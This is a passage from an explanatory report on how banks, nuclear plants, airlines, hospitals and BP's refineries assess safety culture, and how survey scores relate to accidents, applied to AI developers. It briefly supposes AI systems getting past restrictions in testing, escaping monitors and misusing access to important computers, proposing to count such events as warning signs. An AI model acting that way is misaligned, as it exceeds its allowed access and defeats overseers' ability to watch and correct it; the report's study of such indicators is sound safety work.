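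The company would find it harder to replace the supervisor. It can hire an outsider to conduct the interviews, but the managers under review may decide what that person sees and whether anyone reads the report. DNB and APRA can examine a bank without its invitation. To compare its results with those of other firms, the company would need its rivals to ask their staff the same questions and share the answers. No company can arrange that alone, but British banks did it together through a voluntary body, the Banking Standards Board.

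Bank supervision differs most from an AI company's own review in what happens after a bad result. Commonwealth Bank had to hold extra capital, A$1 billion at first, and its supervisor lifted the requirement in full only after the bank had completed its plan. Dutch bankers feared losing their licence to hold office. If an AI company's own review finds that engineers are afraid to object to a launch, the directors can still launch on schedule.

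## How do nuclear plants, airlines, chemical plants and hospitals assess safety culture?

Industries in which a mistake can kill people began paying attention to culture more than twenty years before DNB sent psychologists into Dutch boardrooms. The term "safety culture" comes from nuclear power. In April 1986 a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded during a test. Advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), through which governments cooperate on nuclear matters, used the term in their report on the accident later that year but did not define it. Their *Safety Culture* (IAEA, 1991) defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that give safety issues the attention they deserve "as an overriding priority". They meant this more literally than NIST does. They expected a plant's owner to put safety above production and project schedules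 where necessary, whereas NIST lets each organisation set its own tolerance for risk.

Staff carelessness was only part of the cause at Chernobyl, though the phrase "safety culture" can suggest that it is why accidents happen. According to Aerossurance's *Chernobyl*, a later review found that the operators had put the reactor into a dangerously unstable state, but that nobody had set a number of the vital operating rules they were thought to have broken. Nor had anyone told them how hazardous this type of reactor was at low power. Power Magazine reports that the inquiry into the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, found that the main deficiencies were in management rather than hardware. The IAEA's advisers described safety culture as both the framework that managers provide and the way staff respond to it.

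They also expected every organisation to respond to their description with "But this is what we do already", so they added more than a hundred questions for self-examination, which they did not want used as a yes/no checklist. For example, can managers identify a case in which someone's attitude to safety decided a promotion? When safety delays the start-up of a plant, do managers use the occasion to show that safety comes first? What would an operator do on reaching a step in a written procedure that looked like a mistake? These questions call for an example or a description of conduct, whereas most of NIST's documentation questions for Govern 4.1 can be answered by producing a file. A plant may still judge itself too favourably when it answers them.

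### Can culture prevent accidents?

Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some technologies no culture could prevent every accident. The parts of these systems interact in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot see, which he called complexity. The systems are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too fast for anyone to stop and think. In such a system, small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster before anyone understands what is happening. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more parts that can interact.

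Perrow also thought that these systems needed contradictory kinds of management. Tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses, while complexity requires people on the spot who are free to improvise. He doubted that an organisation could have both.

Partly in reaction, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and their collaborators studied nuclear plants, aircraft carriers and the electricity grid to see how they avoided accidents, as Thomas Dietterich (2018) recounts in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organisations, later condensed the findings on these high-reliability organisations into five habits:

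- Preoccupation with failure: several times a day, sailors on a carrier walk the flight deck in a line, looking for loose bolts or scraps that an engine could suck in.
- Reluctance to simplify: control-room operators check a surprising reading against a second instrument before they decide that the gauge is wrong. At Three Mile Island, operators took a light to mean that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close.
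- Sensitivity to operations: nurses and doctors on a ward meet briefly at the start of a shift to discuss which patients are getting worse and where they are short of staff.
- Commitment to resilience: nuclear crews train regularly in a replica control room, where instructors confront them with combinations of faults.
- Deference to expertise: the most junior sailor on a carrier's deck can halt landings on seeing a hazard, without asking an officer.

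The last habit is relevant to Perrow's contradiction. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains the reply to Perrow, which is that these organisations centralise goals and culture but decentralise decisions. A navy can trust a nineteen-year-old to stop a landing because it has drilled everyone on deck in the same priorities.

This reply shows that the combination is possible, but not that it prevents accidents. The researchers picked organisations with good records and looked for what they had in common. Other organisations may have had the same habits and suffered accidents anyway. Carriers and nuclear plants can also afford training and spare staff that an ordinary firm would regard as waste. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories on the American nuclear arsenal. Although the arsenal had never had an accidental detonation,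 he found a string of close calls that fitted Perrow's theory better. Perrow's theory also has a weakness, since his supporters can attribute any long run without an accident to luck.

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply lessons from industrial disasters to AI. They argue that such disasters are not freak events, because people at Chernobyl, Bhopal and elsewhere knew of the hazards beforehand, but social, political and economic pressures kept anyone from acting. If so, better culture could prevent more accidents than Perrow allowed. However, managers at the time may have had hundreds of warnings to choose from, and investigators know which one mattered only in hindsight. Both sides think culture has some value, but Perrow's argument is a reason to also limit the damage a system can do, in case the people running it fail.

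### Nuclear plants: peers and inspectors

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff on loan from other plants, visit each plant about every two years to watch crews at work and question them. The World Association of Nuclear Operators has organised similar peer reviews internationally since Chernobyl. Reviewers can use INPO's list of ten traits of a healthy safety culture, among them a questioning attitude, a respectful work environment and an environment for raising concerns. INPO breaks each trait down into behaviour a visitor might see.

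The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) rates each plant but does not publish the ratings, so staff can be frank more easily but the public cannot check the results. Membership is voluntary, but other chief executives in the industry hear about a poor rating, and the industry's mutual insurer takes ratings into account when it sets premiums. After Three Mile Island, operators also knew that one company's accident could ruin all of them. AI developers may or may not feel that they share such an interest.

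The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the plants, published a policy statement on safety culture on 14 June 2011. The NRC (2011) explained that weaknesses in culture, including production pressure, poor communication and the lack of a questioning attitude, had caused past incidents or made them worse. An NRC brochure defines nuclear safety culture as the values and behaviour that result when leaders and individuals commit themselves to "emphasize safety over competing goals". According to ISHN's *Traits of a positive safety culture*, the nine accompanying traits particularly concern conflicts between safety and production, schedule or cost.

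This statement is a close precedent for Govern 4.1. The Day's *NRC issues safety culture policy* reports that the commission wanted a "safety-first focus" but did not impose the guidance as regulation. Dave Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer and critic of the industry, wrote sarcastically in *NRC and Safety Culture* (2014) that the NRC had officially declared positive safety cultures "swell" but had taken no steps to require them.

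His criticism is right about the statement but leaves out the inspectors. In 2006 the NRC changed its Reactor Oversight Process, its system for inspecting and grading reactors, to take more account of culture. The changes followed the discovery in 2002 that leaking acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, whose owner had put off an inspection. An inspector who finds a fault now also records which aspect of culture contributed most to it, such as staff ignoring a procedure or managers deciding on a risky course. If the same aspect turns up in many findings, the NRC can raise it with the company. If a plant's performance declines far enough, the NRC may ask for an independent assessment of its safety culture, and in the worst cases it carries out its own.

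The NRC therefore infers culture from faults that it has legal power to pursue. In another brochure, the NRC states that it does not "monitor or trend" the traits, but that information on a plant's compliance may point to problems in its culture. This way, inspectors do not have to defend an opinion about attitudes. But a plant with a bad culture and no faults yet may attract little attention.

An executive order of 23 May 2025 directed the NRC to revise its regulations, including the Reactor Oversight Process, to reduce unnecessary burdens, and to issue final rules within eighteen months. The NRC's policy statement could lose influence even if its wording stays the same, because that influence depends on what inspectors look at. Adopting Govern 4.1 gives an organisation something like the NRC's statement, but without the inspections.

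### Cockpits and wards

Aviation regulators in many countries require airlines to run a safety management system, a documented set of processes for finding hazards, controlling them and checking that the controls work. An auditor can check the documents, but some airlines also run line operations safety audits, in which trained observers sit behind the pilots on ordinary flights. The observers note each threat the crew meets (such as bad weather or a confusing instruction), each error the crew makes and whether the crew catches it. The airline agrees beforehand not to punish anyone for what the observers see, and the observers leave out names.

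Such audits find errors that don't appear in accident reports because the crew corrected them. They can also show that crews across a fleet have stopped following a checklist that looks sound on paper. Pilots may fly more carefully when a stranger sits behind them, much as the Dutch directors tried to behave well in front of DNB, but the observer still sees them carry out a real flight. Airlines combine these observations with the industry's confidential reporting schemes. Aviation's reputation for safety doesn't guarantee that every company in it has a good safety culture. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes Boeing's culture as a source of unsafe design choices despite the industry's general emphasis on safety.

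Hospitals rely more on questionnaires. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality released a survey of hospital staff in 2004 and a revised version in 2019. The revised survey covers ten areas, including teamwork, staffing and pace of work, response to error, handovers between shifts, and support from management. Staff say how far they agree with statements such as "In this unit, staff feel like their mistakes are held against them". They also say how often staff report mistakes that were caught before reaching the patient, and whether staff speak up when a more senior colleague does something unsafe.

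For each area, the hospital calculates the percentage of favourable answers. When a statement describes something bad, such as the one about mistakes, disagreement counts as favourable. Mixing positive and negative statements makes it harder to get a high score by agreeing with everything. Staff also rate their unit overall and state how many safety events they personally reported in the past year. APRA's core statements for banks do not include a question like this about conduct.

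Most of the survey's statements are about the respondent's own unit, where staff know what happens, and hospitals can compare their scores through a shared database. Managers can see, for instance, that nurses in one intensive care unit fear blame and those in the next do not. The survey alone cannot show whether patients in the second unit come to less harm.

### The Baker Panel at BP

A review of BP's five US refineries best shows what several assessment methods can do together. It followed an explosion at the company's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005, which killed 15 people and injured more than 170. The Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, urged BP to commission an outside review of safety culture at the refineries. BP paid for it, according to *Statement from Carolyn W. Merritt, Chairman and CEO, U.S. Chemical Safety Board*.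 The eleven reviewers, led by former secretary of state James Baker, included a union safety specialist, the former head of the navy's reactor programme and Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies how complex systems fail. The report of the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel, drew on more than 700 interviews, a survey, technical reviews and over 340,000 pages of documents.

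The panel's staff chose a cross-section of hourly workers and interviewed them without any representative of BP or the union present. BP's lawyers did attend the interviews with senior refinery managers. Technical consultants spent two weeks at each of four refineries, and at Texas City the panel used an audit already required by BP's settlement with the workplace safety regulator. The panel asked the consultants to check whether staff followed the safety systems in practice or whether these were "paper systems".

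The panel wrote its own survey because it found no suitable questionnaire on process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and leaks from the refining process. The survey contained 65 statements, and 7,451 of the 10,298 employees and contractors (72 per cent) replied. To protect anonymity, the panel promised not to report on any group of fewer than 15 people. The table shows, for three of the statements, the percentage of favourable answers from employees whose jobs exposed them to process hazards.

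| Favourable answer | Toledo | Texas City | Carson | Whiting | Cherry Point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The refinery's culture encourages people to raise process safety concerns | 67 | 72 | 86 | 87 | 95 |
| Workers do bother to report minor incidents and near misses | 56 | 47 | 54 | 62 | 77 |
| Short-term financial goals do not compromise process safety | 54 | 56 | 80 | 69 | 83 |

The panel set a stricter standard than many staff surveys, in which two-thirds agreement would count as a fair result, because the subject was catastrophic accidents. It thought managers should pay attention once about 20 per cent of answers were unfavourable. It also warned that the answers were perceptions rather than facts, and that it had no earlier survey or results from another company to compare them with.

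The survey results were too favourable in places, and the other methods corrected them. Cherry Point had the best scores, and BP's records showed almost no overdue equipment inspections there. But the consultants found several pressure vessels and many pipes overdue for inspection, and the Baker Panel doubted the records. The panel also thought the refinery was overconfident and at times hostile to safety programmes from head office. Even at Cherry Point, views differed by job. About 94 per cent of maintenance managers disagreed that process safety came second to production in their work group, compared with 49 per cent of maintenance technicians and 39 per cent of contractors. APRA later found similar optimism among bank executives.

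At Whiting, staff recorded a hazard for two years, but it remained until the consultants pointed it out. The hazard was pressure building up behind rupture discs, which are thin metal plates that burst when pressure gets too high and let gas escape through a relief valve. Pressure behind a disc may make it burst too late. Staff had noted this pressure in quarterly logs for seven of eight discs on one tower.

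The panel worked after a disaster, when everyone at BP knew which answers would look good, and its charter barred it from determining the cause of the explosion. Its report is therefore good evidence about the state of the refineries in 2006 but weaker evidence that culture caused the accident. The CSB investigated the cause separately and reached a similar view of the company, as the title of its *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels* indicates.

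### How a good injury rate misled BP

Before the explosion, BP had judged process safety mainly by its injury rates. These rates measure personal safety, which concerns slips, falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that usually hurt one worker at a time. American companies commonly count recordable injuries per 200,000 hours of work. BP had reduced its rate, and its managers took this as a sign that the refineries were under control.

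A low injury rate doesn't show that a refinery is safe from explosions, because explosions are so rare that they hardly affect the rate in a normal year. A refinery can reduce injuries by issuing better gloves and enforcing seat belt use while its pipes corrode. Leaks were a more relevant measure, since escaped hydrocarbons can catch fire. At Texas City, reported leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 493 in 2003 and 607 in 2004. BP had these figures, but the Baker Panel concluded that the company apparently did not understand or accept what they indicated. Senior executives also received averages across refineries, which hid the figures for individual sites.

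The panel recommended using lagging and leading indicators together. Lagging indicators, such as leaks, record past failures, while leading indicators, such as overdue inspections, are meant to reveal weaknesses before a failure happens. Neither kind is foolproof, because a rising count of leaks may partly reflect more honest reporting, and equipment can fail the day after an inspection.

AI developers can count how often a chatbot insults a user, gives a forbidden answer or wrongly refuses a harmless request, much as other industries count injuries. These faults matter, and they are common enough to measure from one version to the next. But a falling rate is little evidence about rare and severe failures, such as a system helping someone to build a weapon or misusing its access to important computers. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that a more capable system often scores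 better on particular safety measures without reducing the overall risk. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that benchmarks test a model, while accidents depend on the whole arrangement of people, software and incentives around it.

A developer could count the times a system got past a restriction in testing or a monitor failed to record what the system did, which are analogous to leaks. It could also count known flaws still open after their deadline and safety tests that staff cut short before a release, which are analogous to overdue inspections. No one has yet shown that these counts predict AI accidents, but unlike the rate of rude answers, they would at least direct attention to the defences against a severe failure.

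### What transfers to AI developers

Kroll and colleagues argue that developers wrongly treat AI as too novel for traditional safety methods. They recommend senior posts for safety staff, tolerance for habitual critics, self-examination after near misses, and records that make decisions traceable. David Manheim's *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023) also draws on older industries but focuses on the obstacles, including disagreement over which risks matter most and the lack of standard safety practices.

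The shortage of accidents to learn from is less of an obstacle for AI developers than it seems, because nuclear operators have also had few major accidents and learn mostly from smaller events. Learning this way requires agreement on which events to report. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a proposal that developers decide in advance which events count as reportable incidents, a step a company could take next week.

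The speed of change is harder to deal with. High-reliability organisations limit learning by trial and error, according to *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, whereas AI developers depend on it. A control-room crew may spend decades refining its procedures for the same reactor, but a developer can replace its main model within months and find that the new one behaves differently. Lessons about a particular fault may soon be out of date, though the habit of looking for faults should last longer. Rapid change may even prevent the complacency that comes from years with the same equipment.

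The most serious difficulty is that nobody has settled what safe operation means for general-purpose AI. A reactor has operating limits, and the IAEA's advisers suggested asking staff to list recent violations of them. Refinery workers know that hydrocarbons should stay inside the pipe. Developers of general-purpose AI systems largely write their own limits, and experts disagree about whether those limits are right. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* claims that most AI researchers do not understand how to reduce the overall risk. If so, a survey could find that staff are confident their company controls its hazards even though nobody knows what all the hazards are.

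The difficulty is smaller for AI with a well-defined task. Kroll and colleagues describe a system that used patients' past healthcare costs to estimate how ill they were. It underestimated the needs of Black patients because the health system had spent less on them for equivalent conditions. The developers had worried about bias but missed this source of it. Outsiders could still say what the system should have done and measure the error. Methods from hospitals and refineries should transfer more easily to such a system than to a general-purpose model with millions of uses.

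Staff at an AI company also differ from refinery workers in what they stand to lose. An operator at Texas City had a personal reason to worry about leaks, but many of the people an AI system might harm do not work for the company that developed it. A staff survey cannot record their worries, so assessors would need another way to hear from them.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for third parties to examine safety and security practices at leading AI companies, and its references include a "safety culture ladder" with five levels of maturity. Auditors with access to staff and records could follow much of the Baker Panel's procedure, but assessors without that access have to rely on what a company publishes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which rates companies' published safety policies, gives one policy 75 per cent for "a strong risk culture" because it mentions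 embedding risk-aware practices in daily work. BP might have scored well on the same test, since its stated goal before the explosion was "no accidents, no harm to people".

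## Can a survey measure culture, and do its scores predict accidents?

A staff survey costs much less than sending psychologists into a boardroom or engineers into a refinery, so it is the method an AI developer is most likely to copy. A company that had adopted Govern 4.1 could survey its staff and give its board a percentage within a month. The survey would measure climate directly, but the company would have to infer its culture from the results.

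A valid survey of culture has to meet three conditions. People in the same team should give similar answers, because culture is shared. Teams with different cultures should get different scores. The scores should also be somewhat related to later events, such as accidents, because otherwise they would be of little use.

### Agreement within a team

The best-known index of agreement, r_wg, compares the spread of a team's answers with the spread one would expect if everybody had answered at random. O'Neill (2017), in *An Overview of Interrater Agreement on Likert Scales for Researchers and Practitioners*, gives the formula:

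r_wg = 1 − (observed variance ÷ variance of random answers)

Variance is the average squared distance of the answers from their mean. Suppose staff respond to a statement on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). If they answered at random, each number would be equally likely and the mean would be 3. The squared distances from 3 are 4, 1, 0, 1 and 4, so the variance would be their average, 2. For a scale with A options, the variance of random answers is (A² − 1) ÷ 12.

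Suppose two teams of four people respond to the same survey statement. The first team's answers are 3, 4, 4 and 5, so the variance is 0.5 and r_wg is 0.75. The second team's answers are 2, 4, 5 and 5, so the variance is 1.5 and r_wg is 0.25. Both teams have a mean of 4, so a report that gave only averages would not distinguish them. If the statement was "It is safe to speak up here", one person in the second team disagrees while two colleagues strongly agree, and a manager ought to find out why.

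The index falls below zero when a team's answers vary more than random answers would. If half the members answer 1 and half answer 5, the mean is 3, the variance is 4 and r_wg is −1. Researchers often attribute negative values to chance and reset them to zero. O'Neill criticises this because it discards information. In this example, it would hide the team's split into two camps.

Most surveys combine several statements into a scale, and the version of the index used for scales rises with the number of statements. With an average variance of 1.5, it is 0.40 for two statements, 0.63 for five and 0.77 for ten. Researchers commonly accept 0.70 as adequate, so a company could reach that level by adding statements, even if its staff disagreed just as much.

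Measured agreement also depends on how researchers assume random answers are distributed. *Developing measures to assess constructs from the Inner Setting domain*, a study of questionnaires for clinic staff, reports agreement of 0.73 to 0.91 on seven scales, assuming that random answers spread evenly. Agreement on the same forms fell to between 0.53 and 0.76 when the researchers assumed that random answers lean slightly towards one end, as people's answers often do.

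### Differences between teams

On six of the seven scales, differences between clinics accounted for only 10 to 22 per cent of the variation in scores, and the rest came from differences between people at the same clinic. On the seventh, clinics differed from one another less than colleagues within a clinic did. None of the scales produced clinic averages stable enough to meet the researchers' standard, so any ranking of the clinics would have been unreliable.

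A questionnaire may also measure something real that isn't safety culture. Researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the US gave staff at a nuclear plant one questionnaire about general culture and another about safety culture. According to *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power*, the general questionnaire produced a profile similar to another plant's, but the safety culture questionnaire did not distinguish between groups of staff that the researchers expected to differ.

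Even a survey that passes both tests can be wrong about safety. Workers at one site may all rate its safety highly because they heard the same speech from their manager, while those at another give low marks after a bad year for pay. Only comparing the scores with something outside the questionnaire can reveal this. Many questionnaire developers never made such a comparison, according to *Exploratory analysis of the safety climate and safety behavior relationship*, which criticises most studies for looking only at whether scores differed between, for example, age groups.

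### Do good scores come before fewer injuries?

Many studies have compared survey scores with injuries, and researchers have pooled their results in meta-analyses. They usually express the relationship as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. Here a negative correlation means that workplaces with better scores tend to have fewer injuries, and zero means no relationship.

In 2009 Christian and colleagues pooled 90 studies of workplace safety. The correlation between safety climate and accidents was −0.39 when they compared the average scores of groups or organisations, but only −0.14 when they compared individuals. One worker's score partly reflects temperament and luck, which matter less in an average. Only 12 of the studies followed workplaces over time, so most of this evidence shows a correlation at one point in time rather than prediction.

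The order of measurement matters because injuries can change survey answers. In a typical study, researchers survey staff and then look up the previous year's injuries. Workers who saw a colleague break a leg that year may rate the company's attention to safety lower. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies of injuries that happened after the survey from studies of injuries that happened before it.

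| What the studies compared | Correlation | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| A group's climate and its later injuries | −0.24 | 11 |
| Earlier injuries and the group's climate | −0.29 | 10 |
| Earlier injuries and an individual's view of climate | −0.16 | 32 |

Beus and colleagues concluded that injuries predict safety climate better than climate predicts injuries, but their two group-level figures are too close, and come from too few workplaces, to give that ranking much support. An earlier meta-analysis by Sharon Clarke found the reverse. Climate correlated at −0.33 with later injuries and −0.22 with earlier ones, though she combined groups with individuals. The safer conclusion is that injuries and climate affect each other, so a low score after an accident may partly reflect the accident itself.

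Some questionnaires also inflate the link with past injuries because they include questions about how dangerous the job is. Roofing is dangerous however careful the employer is, and roofers get hurt more often than clerks. Questions about danger therefore raise the correlation without measuring anything managers do. Half of the questionnaires in which Beus and colleagues found irrelevant content had such questions.

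Their correlation between climate and later injuries, the one that tests prediction, is small at −0.24. Climate accounts for about 6 per cent of the differences in injuries between groups. If both measures followed a bell curve, about 58 per cent of the groups with above-average climates would have below-average injuries, compared with 50 per cent if the two were unrelated. The strength of the relationship also varied so much between workplaces that in some it may be absent or reversed.

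They also found that the link between survey scores and later injuries weakened as the period of observation grew longer, so an old score is a poor guide to injuries. Of all the topics in the questionnaires, only what staff thought of managers' commitment to safety predicted injuries consistently, with a correlation of −0.30.

Later researchers still cite these meta-analyses with confidence. Based on them, *How Is Safety Climate Formed?*, by He et al. (2019), calls climate "a robust predictor of safety outcomes". The description is fair if "robust" means that researchers keep finding the relationship, but it would be wrong to infer that a good score makes a particular workplace safe.

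### The survey of American nuclear plants

Injury rates are a poor guide to the risk of disaster, as BP discovered at Texas City. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, compared survey scores with events closer to a nuclear accident than injuries are, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns. Two worked for the NRC and the third for the operators' own institute, so they had data that outsiders rarely see.

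In the summer of 2010 the survey went to 6,333 randomly chosen employees and long-term contractors, about a hundred at each of 63 sites, and 48 per cent replied. The sites were all but two of those operating in the country. The final questionnaire had sixty statements in nine groups, including willingness to raise concerns, training, and a questioning attitude. Morrow and colleagues compared each site's average score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and the same measures in 2011. The table gives seven of these measures, with an asterisk where the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

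| Measure of performance | Correlation with score, same year | Correlation with score, next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Safety complaints that staff took to the NRC | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings that inspectors linked to aspects of culture | −0.39* | −0.20 |
| Extra oversight by the NRC | −0.23 | −0.30* |
| Chemical impurities in the plant's systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
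| Events caused by human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 | −0.25 |

Of the eleven measures, six correlated significantly with the overall score in the same year and seven in the next, but only three did in both. Each figure is also imprecise because there were only 63 sites. The correlation of −0.27 with later shutdowns is compatible with a true value between about −0.02 and −0.49. Correlations for a single topic could also disappear within a year. Plants whose staff rated their training more highly tended to have fewer shutdowns in 2010 (a correlation of −0.46), but there was almost no relationship in 2011 (−0.09).

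The 2011 figure for worker accidents, −0.25, fell just short of significance, while another measure's −0.26 was significant. That difference is too small to base a theory on, although the lack of a significant link with worker accidents would fit the lesson of Texas City.

The 2011 figures are better evidence of prediction than the 2010 figures because the survey came before them. But a plant with problems in 2010 probably still had some of them a year later. A regulator or a board would be paying for a better forecast than the plant's existing record already gives, and Morrow and colleagues did not test whether the survey provides one.

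They also used all nine topics together to explain each measure. The topics accounted for 52 per cent of the differences between plants in complaints to the NRC in 2010, but a formula with nine variables will fit 63 plants fairly well by chance. The standard correction for this lowers the figure to 43 per cent, which is still high. For the 2011 inspection findings, it lowers the figure from 10 per cent to below zero.

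Where staff saw less of a questioning attitude around them, more people complained to the regulator in both years (−0.41 and −0.48). Morrow and colleagues suggest that staff take their concerns outside when they are less confident that the plant will deal with them. If so, a developer that hears few complaints from its own staff should also check how many are going to journalists and officials.

Survey questions are more useful when they ask workers what happens around them than when they ask about their own sense of duty, which people readily endorse. Plant workers agreed almost unanimously with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns", giving them an average of 6.5 out of 7, but these answers had little relation to most of the performance measures. Nobody has established a threshold above which a culture is healthy, so a good score on any topic has no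 agreed absolute meaning.

Elizabeth Sheedy and colleagues at Macquarie University in Sydney developed a comparable questionnaire for banks. It measures risk climate, which covers whether staff think the bank values risk management, whether people tackle risk issues early or avoid them, and how their immediate manager behaves. In large banks, they found that better scores went with better behaviour towards risk. But they relied largely on employees' own reports of that behaviour, which is an easier test than predicting losses or fines.

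### Why disasters are harder to predict

None of the 63 nuclear sites had a meltdown in 2010 or 2011, so the study could not test whether its survey predicts them. A survey that predicts shutdowns might also predict meltdowns, since both can start with neglected faults. If a severe accident happened once in every thousand years of running a plant, researchers would expect to wait about sixteen years for one among 63 sites, and one accident is not enough to calculate a correlation.

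Researchers have to use precursors, lesser events that could have led to an accident. *Leading and lagging* (Payne et al., 2010) studied process safety climate and incidents among chemical industry workers, and treated climate as both an effect of past incidents and a possible warning of new ones. This study is closer to what an AI developer needs than a study of trips and falls.

The small number of developers is an even greater obstacle. A researcher would need about 130 organisations to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a correlation of −0.24, and far fewer companies develop the most advanced AI systems. Comparing teams within a company would provide more cases, if the teams did similar work and recorded the same kinds of incident. Until someone does this, the claim that a survey predicts AI accidents is an extrapolation from other industries, where the correlation is modest and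 the events studied are smaller.

### How a score can mislead

An employee who is afraid to tell her manager about a fault has the same reason to be careful when answering a questionnaire. Even if the form doesn't ask for her name, her department, grade and years of service could identify her. The most frightened team in a company may therefore give reassuring answers.

Fear also affects the accident records that researchers use to check the scores. Beus and colleagues cite an official audit which suggested that American workers don't report up to two-thirds of injuries and illnesses, partly because they fear discipline or losing a bonus. A workplace where people hide injuries and also flatter the company in surveys will look safe on both measures, which strengthens the correlation used to validate the survey.

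Another problem is that many people do not reply. More than half of those invited at Australia's five largest banks did not answer APRA's survey, and neither did half of the American nuclear workers. Some were busy or on holiday. Others may have thought that answering would change nothing, which is an attitude that a culture survey should detect. A high response rate reduces this problem, unless managers achieve it by watching staff fill in the form.

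Many studies also take both measures from the same people on the same day. Morrow et al. (2009), in *Relationships between psychological safety climate facets and safety behavior*, had 421 railway maintenance workers report on the climate and their own behaviour in one questionnaire. A worker in a good mood may answer both parts favourably, which creates a correlation even if the climate has no effect on behaviour. This does not fully explain the link with injuries, because Christian and colleagues found that climate was related at least as strongly to official accident records as to the accidents workers reported.

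Managers may coach staff on their answers once a survey score becomes a target. Suppose managers lose part of their bonus if fewer than 85 per cent of their staff say it is safe to speak up. Some will listen more carefully. Others will remind staff, a week before the survey, of the ways the company welcomes feedback, or hint that a poor result would bring unwelcome attention from head office. A correlation between scores and accidents that researchers found when managers had little reason to influence the answers may not hold under such a scheme. The incentives that NIST recommends under Govern 4.1 could therefore ruin the measure if a company ties them to survey scores.

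### An invented AI developer

A hypothetical company surveys all 400 of its staff, and 240 respond. Of these, 192 say they are comfortable raising concerns, and the company tells its board that 80 per cent of staff feel able to speak up.

The board should first ask about the 160 people who did not answer. If none of them is comfortable, the true share is 192 out of 400, or 48 per cent. If all of them are, it is 352 out of 400, or 88 per cent. If half are, it is 68 per cent. Treating the 240 who answered as a random sample would give a margin of error of about five points either way, but that margin covers only chance variation in random sampling, and these people chose whether to answer.

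The overall figure also doesn't show a difference between two groups. All 20 executives are comfortable raising concerns, but only 5 of the 12 people who test the company's models before release are. The testers are the staff most likely to find a dangerous flaw, but they make up only a twentieth of the replies. If the other seven also became comfortable, the overall result would rise only from 80 to 83 per cent, which few directors would notice.

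The company may not be able to publish the testers' result without breaking its promise of anonymity. The Baker Panel's minimum of 15 people per group would require combining the testers' answers with those of a larger department. A reasonable compromise is to let an outsider see the results for small teams and interview their members, without giving the answers to their managers.

The company also records the concerns that staff raise through its official channel. Staff raised 12 in the past year. Managers answered 9 of them within 30 days, and 3 of the concerns changed a decision.

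| Figure | What the board can conclude | What it still does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 192 of 240 are comfortable raising concerns | Most of those who replied gave a favourable answer | What the other 160 think, and whether fear affected the replies |
| 20 of 20 executives are comfortable | Executives report no difficulty | Whether their staff would tell them bad news |
| 5 of 12 testers are comfortable | Seven testers did not give the favourable answer | Whether they fear punishment, expect no result or have no strong view |
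| Staff raised 12 concerns | People used the channel 12 times | How many concerns they kept to themselves or settled informally |
| Managers answered 9 within 30 days | Most replies were prompt | Whether the replies dealt with the problem, and what happened to the other three |
| 3 concerns changed a decision | Raising a concern can have an effect | Whether the changes were important, and whether the other nine deserved one |

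The low count of 12 concerns among 400 people is meaningful only if we know how many there were to raise. If 15 people noticed something worrying, 12 reports would be an excellent result, but if 60 did, four out of five stayed silent. A rise to 30 next year would be just as ambiguous, because staff might have found more faults or become less afraid to report them.

The board needs evidence that would differ between a safe company and one where staff are afraid to report problems. Outsiders could interview the testers about a recent release, as in the Dutch model, and compare their answers with the official record. If the testers mention two worries and both are on file, the low count probably reflects few problems. If they mention ten and only two are on file, the count is low because worries went unrecorded, and the outsiders would still have to ask why. Some testers may have feared for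 their jobs, while others may have fixed the fault themselves.

Interviews also help with questions that the company did not think to ask. *I Asked 30,000 People in the Nuclear Industry About Safety Culture* describes a six-year programme that combined a survey with interviews of managers and group discussions among the workforce. Staff who feel free to raise concerns may still not know what to look for. The NRC treats comfort in raising concerns as an important part of safety culture but not the whole of it, according to *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture*.

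Decision logs would show who objected to a release, what managers knew when they approved it and why they went ahead. The company should also review the faults that users found later. It may have a problem with testing if nobody had noticed a fault before release, but the problem is more likely to be one of culture if three engineers had discussed the fault in a private chat and none had reported it.

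Delayed launches are stronger evidence than favourable answers, because the company gives something up when it delays. The reason for the delay matters, since a product may also be late because it did not work or marketing wanted another date. A year without any delays proves little on its own, but it would be worrying if the logs showed that testers had asked for more time four times and managers had refused every request.

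### Maturity scores based on the AI RMF

Another way to measure an organisation is to have someone rate its practices. *Evolving AI Risk Management* (2024), by Ravit Dotan and colleagues, proposes a maturity model based on the AI RMF. Maturity models describe the typical stages through which organisations develop an ability, from occasional efforts to established routines. In technology management they date from the 1980s, with well-known examples for software development and cybersecurity. NIST has a very simple one for privacy, with stages called "Ready, Set, Go".

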